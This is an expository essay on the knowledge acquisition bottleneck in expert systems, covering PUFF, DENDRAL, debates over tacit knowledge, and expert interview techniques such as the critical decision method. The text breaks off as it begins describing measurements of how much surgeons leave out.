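# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck: getting experts, and language models, to report their know-how

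## Expert systems and the problem of filling them with knowledge

An expert system is a computer program that applies a store of specialist knowledge to problems a human expert would otherwise handle, such as diagnosing a disease or working out the structure of a molecule. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and industry took them up in the 1980s. The obvious source of knowledge was a person who already did the job well. Knowledge acquisition means getting knowledge into such a system from any source, including refining and correcting it later. Elicitation is the part that draws knowledge out of a person through questions or tasks. Elicitation proved difficult because highly skilled specialists often could not state how they did their work.

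In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) take the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and they credit much of expert systems' success to the narrowness. An expert system also differs from other programs that contain knowledge, because it keeps its knowledge as separate, readable statements that people can inspect, change and use for more than one purpose. An ordinary payroll program contains a good deal of tax law, but the programmer has built the law into fixed steps, so nobody can ask the program how the tax bill would change with two more deductions.

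### Rules, certainty and the knowledge engineer

Those statements are stored in the knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts of the specialty. A separate program, the inference engine, works out what follows from them in a particular case. Most of the statements are if-then rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests that Stanford University developed with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. In plain words, if the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood, total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value, and the share of that capacity still filled after a full breath out is at least 10 points above prediction, then there is strong evidence that the obstructive disease is emphysema.

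"Strong evidence" corresponds to 0.9 on a scale where 1.0 means definite. The number represents the expert's confidence in the rule, so the expert has to supply it along with the rule.

PUFF's inference program works backwards from the question. To determine which type of disease a patient has, it finds the rules whose "then" part concludes something about the type and checks their conditions one by one. The instrument measures lung capacity directly, but the program has to infer the severity of the obstruction, so it finds the rules that conclude something about severity and checks their conditions the same way, until it reaches measurements or items in the patient's record.

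When rules disagree, PUFF chooses the conclusion with the highest combined certainty. In a sample case that Feigenbaum reproduces, two measurements each indicated moderately severe obstruction with certainty 0.7, and a third indicated severe obstruction with certainty 0.9. PUFF combined certainties by having each new piece of evidence close a fraction of the remaining gap to full certainty, equal to that evidence's own certainty. The two weaker indications therefore combined to 0.7 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91, just above 0.9, so PUFF concluded that the obstruction was moderately severe. The scheme came from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing infections, and Feigenbaum conceded that it was ad hoc. He thought it was more important for doctors to find the arithmetic natural and easy to follow than for it to be rigorous.

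The emphysema rule links a pattern of measurements to a diagnosis without describing what emphysema does to a lung. Bobrow and colleagues call systems of this kind shallow, because they reason in short chains and have no model of how a disease causes its symptoms. They nevertheless judged the approach the most effective one then available for most applications. Such a system depends heavily on the expert, because without a model of physiology it cannot work out a rule that the expert forgot to mention.

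The knowledge engineer draws out the expert's knowledge and puts it into the knowledge base. The name goes back to 1968, when the British researcher Donald Michie called one of Feigenbaum's programs "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum found the phrase unpronounceable and shortened it. In his description, the knowledge engineer works intensively with an expert while looking for programming tools that fit the task, and invents new ones where none do. She builds early versions of the system and reorganizes them as the growing knowledge base strains the design. She also makes the program's reasoning visible to its users, so that they can add new insights they have while working on real problems.

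### Why knowledge became the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, put so much weight on this job because he thought a program's power to solve problems was "primarily a consequence of the specialist's knowledge" and only very secondarily a matter of how general or powerful its inference method was. He offered this in his 1977 paper as a hypothesis from experience, including experience of people, who also reason weakly outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Much early work in artificial intelligence had looked instead for powerful general methods of reasoning. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalls that the General Problem Solver, a leading program of the early 1960s, held perhaps two dozen facts about whatever domain it was working in.

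Most of the evidence came from DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that infers a molecule's structure from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and records the fragments. DENDRAL generates candidate structures and tests them against the data, which was a standard method by then. In one problem, its knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. When the team added a simple theory for interpreting readings from a second instrument, only the correct structure remained. This result does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the program gained new data along with the new knowledge. DENDRAL's performance across molecular families offers a clearer comparison. It used the same method of reasoning for every family, but when it worked from instrument data, it rivalled human experts only on the small number for which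 Feigenbaum's chemist collaborators had supplied their specialist knowledge.

If an expert system's performance depends mostly on its knowledge, then how fast it can be built depends on how fast someone can obtain that knowledge. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building practical systems, and the term "bottleneck" remained in use. He first used it to explain why his group had written Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of mass spectrometry from recorded spectra instead of getting them from experts.

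### PUFF, a quick success

The paper that named the bottleneck opens with PUFF, a system that had little trouble with it. PUFF was designed to read the measurements from a patient's breathing tests, along with a few facts such as sex, age and smoking history, and print the diagnosis a lung specialist would have written. No textbook recorded the rules for this. According to *PUFF*, a later history by Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), both physicians and engineers had found it difficult even to describe the diagnostic process before they began.

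The knowledge engineers took MYCIN, removed its rules about infectious disease and kept the inference program. With an expert physiologist at the medical center, they then chose 100 cases to span the range of lung disorders. As each piece of knowledge emerged, they wrote it as a rule, added it to the system and ran more cases. The expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps and inconsistencies in what he had told them, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. Each failure gave him and the engineers something specific to discuss, and by repairing the failures they arrived at 55 rules.

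This took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, a rate of more than one rule an hour. Feigenbaum adds, with evident surprise, that it took less than 10 person-weeks of engineering.

The team then tested the rules on 150 cases that had not been used to make them. PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and the standard for a match. The stricter standard required the program to give the same degree of severity as the expert, and the looser one allowed it to be one degree off, which probably accounts for part of the highest figures.

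Agreeing with an expert is also different from being right about the patient, and a second test makes the difference easier to see. Aikins and colleagues report that the team ran a later version of PUFF on 107 cases, revised its rules until the collaborating physiologist was satisfied, and then froze it. PUFF and two physicians, its own expert and one from another medical center, then each interpreted 144 new cases. When diagnoses within one degree of severity counted as a match, PUFF agreed with its own expert 96% of the time and with the outside physician 89% of the time. The two physicians agreed with each other 92% of the time, so by this measure PUFF was nearly as close to the outside physician as its own expert was.

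The outside physician reported a diffusion defect, the impaired passage of gas into the blood, in 35 diagnoses, while PUFF's expert reported it in 53 and PUFF in 52. PUFF also reported obstructive disease more often than either doctor did, but on diffusion its rules seem to reproduce its expert's threshold for calling something a defect. A knowledge base built from a single expert tends to do this. It is a fault only if the expert's threshold is a poor one, and agreement figures don't measure that.

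The hospital found PUFF useful anyway. It had run the program routinely since 1979, on about ten patients a day, and had used it on more than 4,000 by the time Aikins and colleagues wrote. The staff accepted about 85% of the program's reports unchanged. Most of the edits added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF had no knowledge of.

Fifty hours is a poor guide to what other projects should expect. Aikins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the problem carefully. The field was narrow, and nearly everything needed for a diagnosis came from one laboratory, whose measurements were already in a computer. Specialists phrased their reports in much the same way each time, and the physicians wanted the project to succeed. The 50 hours also produced only a first version, and the one used in the hospital had grown to 400 rules. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation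 used to check and complete its computer orders, took far more work. Bobrow and colleagues report that more than 50 person-years went into it after the first prototype, as it grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500, although roughly half of the added rules covered new machines and new duties.

### What experts know and what they can tell

Feigenbaum made two claims about experts based on a decade of such projects, and most later work on elicitation depends on how one interprets the two together.

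Feigenbaum argued that much of an expert's knowledge is private, though the expert is not hiding it, because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing." This knowledge is largely a stock of good guesses and good practice built up by experience. Feigenbaum pointed to the way professions train their members. If textbooks held what the masters know, there would be little need for a doctorate or a medical internship, which he regarded as apprenticeships.

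The second claim is that another person can uncover this private knowledge through painstaking analysis, and that experts can sometimes uncover it themselves. Feigenbaum said this requires the expert to be working on a large number of highly specific problems. A physiologist might be shown a wrong diagnosis of a particular patient, for example, rather than asked how one diagnoses lung disease.

Feigenbaum's group had done this deliberately while building DENDRAL. In the interview with the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum recounts that they would show intentionally poor results from the program to their chemist, Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry. Djerassi would call them stupid, and the team would then ask what he knew about mass spectrometry that they did not. An expert who has trouble describing good practice may find it easy to say what is wrong with a bad answer,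 and the correction is often a rule.

Feigenbaum told the same interviewer that he was "not at all a believer in this thing called tacit knowledge". He allowed that people use knowledge without being aware of it, but said it stays tacit only until somebody draws it out by interviewing them about specific situations.

The idea he was rejecting comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1966), in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". This is almost word for word Feigenbaum's first claim, but the two disagree about the second. Four years earlier, Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had given the example of riding a bicycle. Knowing how to ride one does not mean that he can tell anyone how he keeps his balance. He may have no idea how he does it, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to ride.

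The example involves two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of facts is knowing that something is so, for instance that a certain pattern of lung measurements suggests emphysema. A person who has it can normally state it, and others can check the statement. Know-how is the ability to do something well, whether or not the person can say how. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person cannot fully state when asked. An expert system like PUFF can hold only statements, so its builders have to turn the expert's know-how into statements of fact and hope that little is lost.

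Like Polanyi's cyclist, an expert may be unable to explain a skill or may explain it wrongly, and the wrong explanation is worse for the knowledge engineer. An expert who says "I don't know how I do it" at least tells the engineer where the gap is. A confident but mistaken account leaves the gap hidden. Because the skill does not depend on the account, the expert's own performance will not expose the mistake, though a program built from the account may.

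PUFF partly supports Feigenbaum's view. Its 55 stated rules reproduced most of a specialist's conclusions on patients the rule-makers had not considered, so a useful amount of that skill could be put into words. But the tests compared only conclusions, so they could not show that the physiologist reached his by the steps the rules describe, and the hospital did not need to know. Interpreting a table of lung measurements is also easier to put into words than cycling, because the evidence is already in numbers and the result is a sentence.

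The same question arises again with language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. They perform well at many tasks although nobody writes their know-how into them as rules, and when asked how they reached an answer, they reply fluently. That reply may be as wrong as the cyclist's theory of balance, and even a true one may not help anyone who tries to follow it.

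## Judging whether an expert's skill can be put into words

A knowledge engineer has to find out early in a project whether her expert can tell her enough about the skill in question, because the answer determines which methods are worth trying and sometimes whether the project should go ahead. She doesn't have to settle whether Feigenbaum or Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge in general. D'Agapeyeff hypothesizes in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, a commentary from the late 1980s, that getting know-how out of people may be easy, hard or next to hopeless, depending on the particular expert and expertise.

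Researchers at Loughborough University who built expert systems in the 1980s met people at both ends of this range. An expert in diagnosing damp in buildings talked fluently about the work. A specialist in computer networks could recognise a faulty modem but could not list the symptoms. The specialist's failure to answer shows only that one question did not work, which could have happened for several reasons.

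### Five explanations for an expert's silence

Srikanth (1989), in *Structuring Knowledge Acquisition Through Generic Tasks*, listed such reasons while working on a system for pricing stock options. He suspected that the most important was that the engineer doesn't know what to look for. His list and the experience of other builders suggest five explanations, and each predicts something an engineer can check.

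The knowledge may never have been verbal. A mechanic who hears that a bearing is worn may have learned the sound from other worn bearings rather than from a description. Srikanth adds spatial knowledge, which a person may be able to draw but not say. If this explanation is right, people in the trade learn the skill from examples and demonstrations, and recent learners describe it no better than veterans do. The expert would also judge the same case the same way twice, but a colleague working from the expert's description could not match those judgments, and asking the expert better questions would help little.

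Alternatively, the expert may once have been able to put the skill into words, before practice made it automatic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, quote Feigenbaum's comparison with tying shoes. A child has to think hard about each step, but after years of repetition the knowledge is "compiled", like a program translated into the form a machine runs directly, and "no longer needs our conscious attention." Psychologists have studied this effect in the laboratory, but an engineer can look for it more simply. If the words existed once, they should survive in training notes, and a recent trainee should answer more fully than a veteran. D'Agapeyeff mentions getting a first draft of a knowledge base from a junior expert in the same department. However, the trainee may describe beginner's steps that the veteran dropped long ago.

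Some knowledge comes out only in context, so an expert may say little in answer to a general question but a lot about a particular case. D'Agapeyeff reports that when a new combination of circumstances makes a prototype go wrong, the expert will often state a rule on the spot, apparently without thinking, that involves factors the engineer has never heard of. He also remembers an expert who mentioned "blue widgets" in passing during the last stages of a project, when the engineer had not known they existed. If an expert still says little when given real cases, lack of context is probably not the reason.

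An expert may also talk readily but give a respectable account instead of the real one. In D'Agapeyeff's experience, general practitioners seem to jump to a diagnosis and then check that it fits the symptoms. No textbook recommends this, and he suspects that most experts work the same way and are reluctant to admit it at first. In another of his examples, the law relaxed the formalities for settling estates worth less than £5,000. A bank already had safeguards up to that figure, so an experienced employee might well treat an estate of £5,200 the same way, but would probably quote the legal limit if asked for the rule. In such cases, the expert's stated method resembles the manual, but their decisions on real cases depart from it. Other people who do the job will notice this before the engineer does. Many experts have written up their decisions as a series of logical steps for so long that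 they may half believe they decide that way, so not all of them are being evasive.

Ian Neale's review of acquisition methods, *First generation expert systems* (1988), found that system builders tended to give too much weight to textbooks and to experts' own claims about how they solved problems.

The last explanation is that the engineer is at fault. An engineer whose software stores rules will ask for rules, and Srikanth points out that some or all of the expertise may not fit that form. The expert then hesitates when asked "what rule do you use?" but talks easily when given a diagram, a table or a set of old cases. *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* (Nwana, Paton and colleagues, 1991) reviews two programs whose history gives this some support. TEIRESIAS let physicians correct a medical expert system directly, but they never used it, largely because they had to understand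 how the system represented its rules. Its failure led to OPAL, which asked cancer specialists to fill in forms and draw flowcharts in their own terms, such as drugs and toxic reactions. Specialists with little experience of computers were able to enter treatment plans this way. But a treatment plan is easier to state than a diagnosis, because somebody has to work it out explicitly before anyone can follow it. OPAL therefore shows that the form of the question matters, but not how much a better form would help experts describe a less explicit skill.

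The network specialist's trouble with modems fits at least three of these explanations. To tell them apart, an engineer could show the specialist a faulty modem and ask what gave the fault away. An answer would mean that the specialist needed the context to put the knowledge into words. If the specialist couldn't answer but a trainee could list the symptoms, that would suggest the specialist once knew them in words and lost the words through practice. If neither could list them but the specialist still picked out faulty modems reliably, the engineer should collect examples instead of asking for symptoms.

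### Stages of skill and the disappearance of rules

When Feigenbaum compared expertise to shoe-tying, he assumed that experts still use rules without being aware of them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart argued instead that experts cannot state their rules because they no longer use any. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986) blamed the limits of expert systems on a failure to recognize what expert understanding is, which they considered the fifth and last stage of learning a skill. They made the argument again about a decade later, illustrating the stages with a driver and a chess player.

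A novice learns features that anyone can recognise without experience, and rules for acting on them. A novice driver learns to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. A novice chess player learns a value for each piece and exchanges pieces whenever those captured are worth more than those lost.

After some practice, an advanced beginner starts to notice features that have no such definition. The driver hears that the engine is racing, or sees that the car ahead is moving as if its driver were drunk rather than impatient. The chess player sees a weakened king's side. Instructors can still offer maxims, such as "attack a weakened king's side", but the learner has to learn from examples what "weakened" looks like. The first gap between skill and words therefore appears at the second stage, well before the learner is an expert.

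Learners next find that there is too much to notice. A competent performer copes by choosing a plan and attending only to the features that matter to it. A strong club chess player who decides to attack can ignore weaknesses in her own position and concentrate on the pieces defending the enemy king. Nobody can give her a list of which plan suits which position, because positions differ in more ways than anyone can name. A proficient performer no longer has to choose a plan. A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels that the car is going too fast, then works out whether to brake or ease off. An expert doesn't have to work out the response either. The introduction to *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) summarises the Dreyfus brothers' view that, in this last step, the performer moves beyond rules and representations to intuitive responses fitted to the situation.

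If skill develops this way, an expert who supplies a rule on request is giving the engineer something left over from an earlier stage. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare this to Plato's dialogue in which Socrates asks the prophet Euthyphro how he recognises piety and gets examples instead of a standard. Feigenbaum met the same response when he proposed rules to experts. An expert would agree that a rule was true, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, or rocks, or chip designs would know that it wasn't. At that point, Feigenbaum complained, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases." He saw the special cases as an obstacle to finding the rules, while the Dreyfuses thought they were the expertise itself.

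The Dreyfuses therefore predicted that a program built from experts' rules would beat a beginner and might reach useful competence, but would not rival the experts who supplied the rules. Their main evidence is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel began in 1947 with rules of thumb he got from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. Samuel concluded that the masters did not know enough about their own mental processes. His result fits Feigenbaum's theory as well as the Dreyfuses', because an engineer will get poor material from a master who can't recall compiled rules and from one who has none.

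The evidence for the stages is weaker than the Dreyfuses' confident presentation suggests. They say that "we have the necessary data" because everyone is an expert in many things, and the data they mean are reflections on what driving or playing chess is like. This is introspection by skilled people, and its reliability is in dispute.

Their prediction also does not hold in general. PUFF's lung-test reports were nearly as good as its own expert's. In his 2000 retrospect, *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines cites an expert system at a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly that reached the same conclusions as the specialist, Phil, from the same data. It took over work that had taken him 40 hours a month. Both programs worked from instrument readings, so nobody had to describe the sound of a straining engine.

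The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Gaines notes that it did so by searching enormous numbers of moves on special hardware, and that it taught researchers little about how people play. The win doesn't show that the Dreyfuses were wrong, because a machine can master a game without an expert having explained how to play it.

The argument is still useful as a warning that the more a skill depends on recognising things people learn only from examples, the sooner adding stated rules will stop improving the program. For many jobs, the program will be good enough by then.

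### Lasers, crystals and the person who reads the rules

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, came to a similarly pessimistic view by studying laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed British groups that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, and found that none of them got one working from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and learned something important from them that the written sources did not convey. Physicists are articulate and had every reason to write clear papers, so reticence seems an unlikely explanation for the gap.

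Collins and colleagues at the University of Bath later built an expert system to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals, and he described it in his book *Artificial Experts* (1990). Ennals, reviewing the book, quotes Collins's conclusion that expert systems run on "what experts can say about their knowledge". The Dreyfuses made the same objection, but Collins thought that what experts can't explain becomes an insoluble problem only if the builders expect non-experts to use the system.

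One of D'Agapeyeff's examples shows how much a rule can leave to its reader. A system meant to help teachers spot physical abuse had a rule to alert social services if a suspicious condition recurred, the child's account of it was implausible, the bruising had a pattern and the bruises were on the inside of the limbs. An expert stated the rule more or less like this, so in one sense the know-how was easy to put into words. But the teacher has to decide what counts as implausible. The rule also leaves out the specialist's knowledge that a child may lie to protect an abuser. An experienced social worker would supply both pieces of knowledge without noticing, but a new teacher might not.

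Whether a skill can be put into words therefore depends on the listener as well as the expert. PUFF had an easy audience because its reports went to hospital staff who could correct them. Ennals remarks that Collins's conclusion is awkward for companies that sell expert systems, since much of the systems' commercial appeal is that they give a specialist's knowledge to people who lack it.

### Knowledge as something to extract

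A knowledge engineer's idea of what knowledge is affects how they interpret an expert's silence. For *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe did anthropological fieldwork among people who built expert systems, and found that they treated knowledge as something to extract from the expert. Her companion article, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), adds that they counted only some activities as work, and applied the same idea when studying experts. As a result, they left parts of the experts' practice out of the knowledge base, and Forsythe attributes the systems' failures in real situations to those gaps.

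Gaines finds the same picture in the dictionary, which defines an expert as someone who "has" special skill or knowledge, as if it were a substance. We can observe only that a person performs well, and we guess that something they possess explains it. That guess places the expertise entirely inside the expert, when some of it may lie in how the expert deals with a particular situation. An engineer who questions an expert in a meeting room, away from the lung tests or the crystal furnace, may miss part of the expertise she wants to record.

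If we think of knowledge as a substance in the expert's head, then when elicitation produces little, the fault seems to lie with the expert, or at best with how the knowledge was extracted. Srikanth saw this view in the tools of the time, many of which tried to automate elicitation and so remove the engineer as a source of error. He compared this to removing the noise from a telephone line, which doesn't ensure that the right message is sent.

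A knowledge base can be incomplete for reasons other than the one Forsythe gives, such as a short budget or an expert who was too busy, and systems also failed in use for reasons unrelated to their contents. If her explanation is right, the omissions should cluster in the parts of the job that the engineers didn't regard as real work, and someone who later visits the workplace should find them there.

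### Experts who talk freely

D'Agapeyeff's experience did not match this pessimism. His company, Expertech, had sold tools for building expert systems on personal computers since 1984, and he drew on about 2,000 knowledge bases that the firm and its customers had built. He wrote that a confident expert who is comfortable and properly prompted "will exhaust any knowledge engineer," and he called it a mystery how experts had acquired a reputation for being inarticulate and easily bored.

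In an early trial, the company persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend recording how they diagnosed four common but not trivial conditions. By the end they had agreed on draft rules. The drafts were far from complete, and he mentions no test of them on patients, so the trial shows that doctors could produce rules and accept each other's, but not whether the rules were any good. In later, larger projects, a Finnish bank used about 3,000 rules to advise its branches on loans to farmers, and British Petroleum sent a system for diagnosing burner faults to its 30 refineries.

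Like the Dreyfuses, he says that experts mostly link familiar situations directly to actions instead of reasoning through alternatives, but he disagrees with them about whether anyone can write the links down. Feigenbaum's 10,000 special cases would make a system meant to cover all of medicine unworkable, but a bank that cares only about farm loans can manage 3,000.

His optimism had conditions. He thought the expert must be a volunteer, and that a project was very probably doomed if management had conscripted the expert. Somebody must keep prompting the expert, preferably while running the program on real problems, because he considered interviews without such prompts a dubious source of rules. The task should be narrow, with subtasks that are easy to identify. He also admitted that know-how is occasionally too intangible to program, and that an expert may expect to be able to explain how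 he uses analogies "until he comes to try".

There are good reasons to discount his evidence. He says it is mainly anecdotal, and his company's business depended on managers believing that elicitation works. Some of the 2,000 knowledge bases were incomplete. He explains that commercial developers could not justify the effort of a strict evaluation, so his commentary gives almost no evidence of how often the programs were right.

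The projects he knew were probably also among the easier ones. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, surveyed companies in the mid-1980s and found that the systems in daily use were relatively simple, typically taking three months to two years of one person's work. They had chosen companies with interesting experience and did not claim that the sample was representative. If businesses mostly choose problems that an expert can talk about, most of the experts on their projects will be able to put their skill into words.

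A second survey nevertheless had similar results. Nwana and colleagues cite a comprehensive British survey from 1989 in which developers said that getting knowledge from the expert was not in itself a problem. They had trouble afterwards, when they had to make sense of all the material, organise it and represent it in the program. This would explain how people could keep calling knowledge acquisition the bottleneck while also reporting that experts talked readily.

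Developers have trouble noticing when an expert gives a respectable account of how they work instead of the real one, because such an expert is pleasant to interview and provides plenty of material. An expert's fluency is a good sign that the interview will be productive, but it is poor evidence that the account is true.

The damp expert and the network specialist are therefore both believable, but neither is typical. In 2000, Gaines judged that transferring expertise to computers had proved feasible in some domains, but that the large-scale transfer that had excited industry in the 1980s had not happened. For a new project, it makes more sense to spend a few days finding out which kind of domain it is in than to start from a general view of experts.

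### A checklist for the first few days

1. Find the person who does the job now. Managers tend to propose a specialist from head office, who may be an excellent reviewer but may not know the practitioners' tricks. In coal mines, for instance, people with long experience underground go to great lengths to keep dirt out of a machine's control unit while tracing a fault, because opening the unit can mean taking the whole machine out of the mine for cleaning. Ask colleagues whom they go to when they are stuck.

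2. Find out whether the expert wants to take part. A keen expert of the second rank is usually a better start than a reluctant one of the first.

3. Ask how people learn the job. If they learn it largely from written or spoken instructions, the words exist somewhere. If they spend years beside someone who already does it well, expect much of the skill to consist of recognising things.

4. Put one general question to the expert, then a real case, and compare the answers. A much fuller answer to the case means that the knowledge needs a context, and every later session should supply one.

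5. Put the same question to a recent trainee. If the trainee says more, use those steps as a draft and have the expert attack it.

6. Before discussing method any further, have the expert decide ten or twenty past cases. Check the decisions against the method the expert described. Where they disagree, believe the decisions.

7. Drop the word "rule" for one session. Let the expert draw, fill in a table, or talk through old files, and see whether more comes out.

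8. Keep a count of exceptions. If each batch of new cases brings as many new exceptions as the last, the rules are not converging, and the task needs to be narrower.

9. Give the expert's account, in writing, to one of the people who will use the system, and ask that person to handle a few cases with it. The places where the user gets stuck are the places where the expert relied on the listener.

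10. Settle how good the program has to be. Stated rules may be enough for a useful assistant whose work a specialist checks, even when they fall well short of the expert.

11. If the expert's decisions are consistent but the explanations are poor after all this, stop pressing for explanations. Use indirect tasks, or collect decisions and infer the rules from them. If the decisions are inconsistent as well, find another expert or another problem.

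## Interviewing experts and finding what they leave out

Once an engineer has reason to think an expert can put at least part of a skill into words, the usual next step is an interview. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts elicitation techniques into three families: analysing the tasks experts usually perform, interviewing them, and setting them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking about it. Interviews are easy to start, but it is hard to tell whether they are complete, because an expert who has left out half of a procedure can sound as thorough as one who has covered all of it.

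### From open conversation to cases

The first session is usually open. The engineer asks the expert what comes in, what goes out, which cases are easy, and which ones colleagues bring to him. At this stage she wants the vocabulary and a rough map of the work more than rules. She should have read the manuals beforehand, although Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that written material is often inadequate even where it is easy to get. An open session lets the expert pick the topics, but he will talk about what interests him or what outsiders normally ask, and the engineer ends up with a long, disorganized transcript.

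In a structured session, the engineer works through the terms and problems from the first conversation and asks the same prepared questions, called probes, about each one. For each fault, she might ask what the expert notices first, what else looks similar, how he tells the two apart, and when he would ignore the sign. The answers supply the conditions and exceptions of a rule, and she can ask again where an answer is missing. But the probes reflect her assumptions about the job. If she thinks of mine maintenance as diagnosis, she will ask about symptoms and may never hear about keeping dirt out of the control unit.

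The third kind of session starts from a case. Suppose an engineer is interviewing Ray, who looks after the pumps at a waterworks. She asks what rules he uses to decide when to shut a pump down. Ray says he does it when the bearing passes 80 degrees, which is also the rule in the manual. She then opens the log and asks about an afternoon last August when he left a pump running at 84. "It had been at 84 all week," he says. "It was hot out." She asks what he would have done if the same pump had been at 70 that morning, and he says he would have shut it down straight away.

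The manual's rule depends only on how hot the bearing is, while Ray's also depends on how fast it is heating up. When the engineer asked for a rule, Ray gave her the manual's because it was the one he knew as a rule. She can find a rough threshold for his own rule by varying the morning temperature until his answer changes. She should change only one detail at a time, or she won't know which one changed his answer.

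She still has only Ray's prediction of what he would do. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory rather than direct knowledge of its causes. She should therefore look in the log for a pump that did heat up quickly and see what Ray did.

Interviewers still need to question experts they have watched at work. *Modeling Expertise*, a 1991 review for the US National Research Council, imagines a technician who finds a flashing light, a dial that is off and a warning tone, and who then checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. An observer cannot tell whether the technician applied three separate rules or recognised the three signs together as one fault. An interviewer can test this by asking what the technician would do if there were no tone.

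The review also describes a 1988 study by Hanisch and colleagues of expert telephone system operators. The operators mostly gave facts about the system when asked to identify its features, but their actions revealed procedures when they had to act in specified situations. This is a reason for an engineer to give experts cases to work through if she wants to know what they do, although the result doesn't show whether the knowledge drawn out was complete.

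### The critical decision method

Ray never experienced the morning when the pump stood at 70. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, preferred to build interviews around events the expert had experienced.

Klein's choice followed from what the commanders told him. They rarely reported considering more than one option at a time. In Klein's account, a commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind, and this brings to mind a goal, a set of things to watch and an obvious first action. If there is time, he imagines carrying the action out, and he looks for another only if he sees it fail. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the most typical harness and realised it would not work, then rejected a second standard piece of equipment. He then thought through a rescue with a ladder belt and went ahead with it, without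 ever comparing the three options side by side. If an interviewer asked him to list the pros and cons he had weighed, he would quite possibly give some, even though he had not weighed them at the time.

In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) presented an interview method for work where time is short and conditions keep changing. They adapted J. C. Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique by adding questions about the cues and judgments behind each decision. Klein and MacGregor had described the procedure in more detail in 1988.

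The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident to discuss. It should be unusual and recent, usually from the previous three months, and one in which someone with less experience might have failed. Incidents involving mistakes are welcome. Routine cases are a poor choice because most trained people can handle them. Klein and MacGregor thought expertise becomes visible at the boundary between the routine and the novel. Unusual incidents can't be scheduled, which is one reason they interviewed people afterwards instead of recording them at work.

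The expert then tells the whole story, and the interviewer rarely interrupts except to clear something up. Klein and MacGregor found that people cooperated more because the interviewer was listening to them rather than interrogating them.

Next they go back over the incident and build a timeline of the order of events, how long each lasted, and what the expert could see and knew at each moment. Drawing a map helps. The timeline exposes contradictions in the first telling, and going over the incident again from a different angle tends to bring back details, as other researchers had found when interviewing eyewitnesses.

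The interviewer marks the decision points on the timeline. These are the moments when someone could reasonably have acted differently, even if the expert did not think of an alternative at the time. Including such moments matters because a commander who acts on recognition may not remember deciding anything. The interviewer can still discuss the choice by asking what a less experienced officer might have done at that moment.

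At each decision point, the interviewer asks a set of questions, called probes. The ones below are typical, and the answers come from Klein and MacGregor's studies of firefighters.

| Probe | Typical question | What firefighters described |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What could you see or hear at this point? | The colour of the smoke, as a sign of how hot the fire was |
| Causes | What was going to affect how this developed? | How the roof was built, which affected whether a crew could go onto it |
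| Goals | What were you trying to achieve, and did it change? | Realising that a fire was too advanced to put out, and evacuating the residents instead |
| Alternatives | What else could someone have done? | A choice between a harness, a strap and a ladder belt |
| Earlier cases | Did this remind you of anything? | A billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned, which led a commander to move a crowd back |
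| Hypotheticals | What if you had not done that? | What the officer expected the fire to do next |

In a study of paramedics, the probes yielded a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims, including some that appear before the standard symptoms. Klein and MacGregor were using the list as the basis for a training video. In another project, they wrote short case studies of data analysts for a sponsor who was considering an expert system. After reading them, the sponsor better understood what the analysts' skill involved and dropped the plan.

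The method was designed for decisions that rest on fast recognition, but Klein and MacGregor concede that cues were particularly hard to obtain for these, and easier when the expert had had time to deliberate. They also point out that people recall vivid events most readily, so the incidents an expert chooses can misrepresent the work. They report that the people they interviewed were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the final write-up, which shows that it matched what the experts believed had happened. Checking whether those beliefs were true would take independent evidence, such as a recording of the radio traffic or an account from a second officer who was there.

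### How much experts leave out

A good interviewer expects an expert to leave things out, but cannot tell how much without something to compare the expert's account with. Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, worked with surgeons there to measure these gaps. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding the decisions and cues behind skilled work. The critical decision method is one of these methods.

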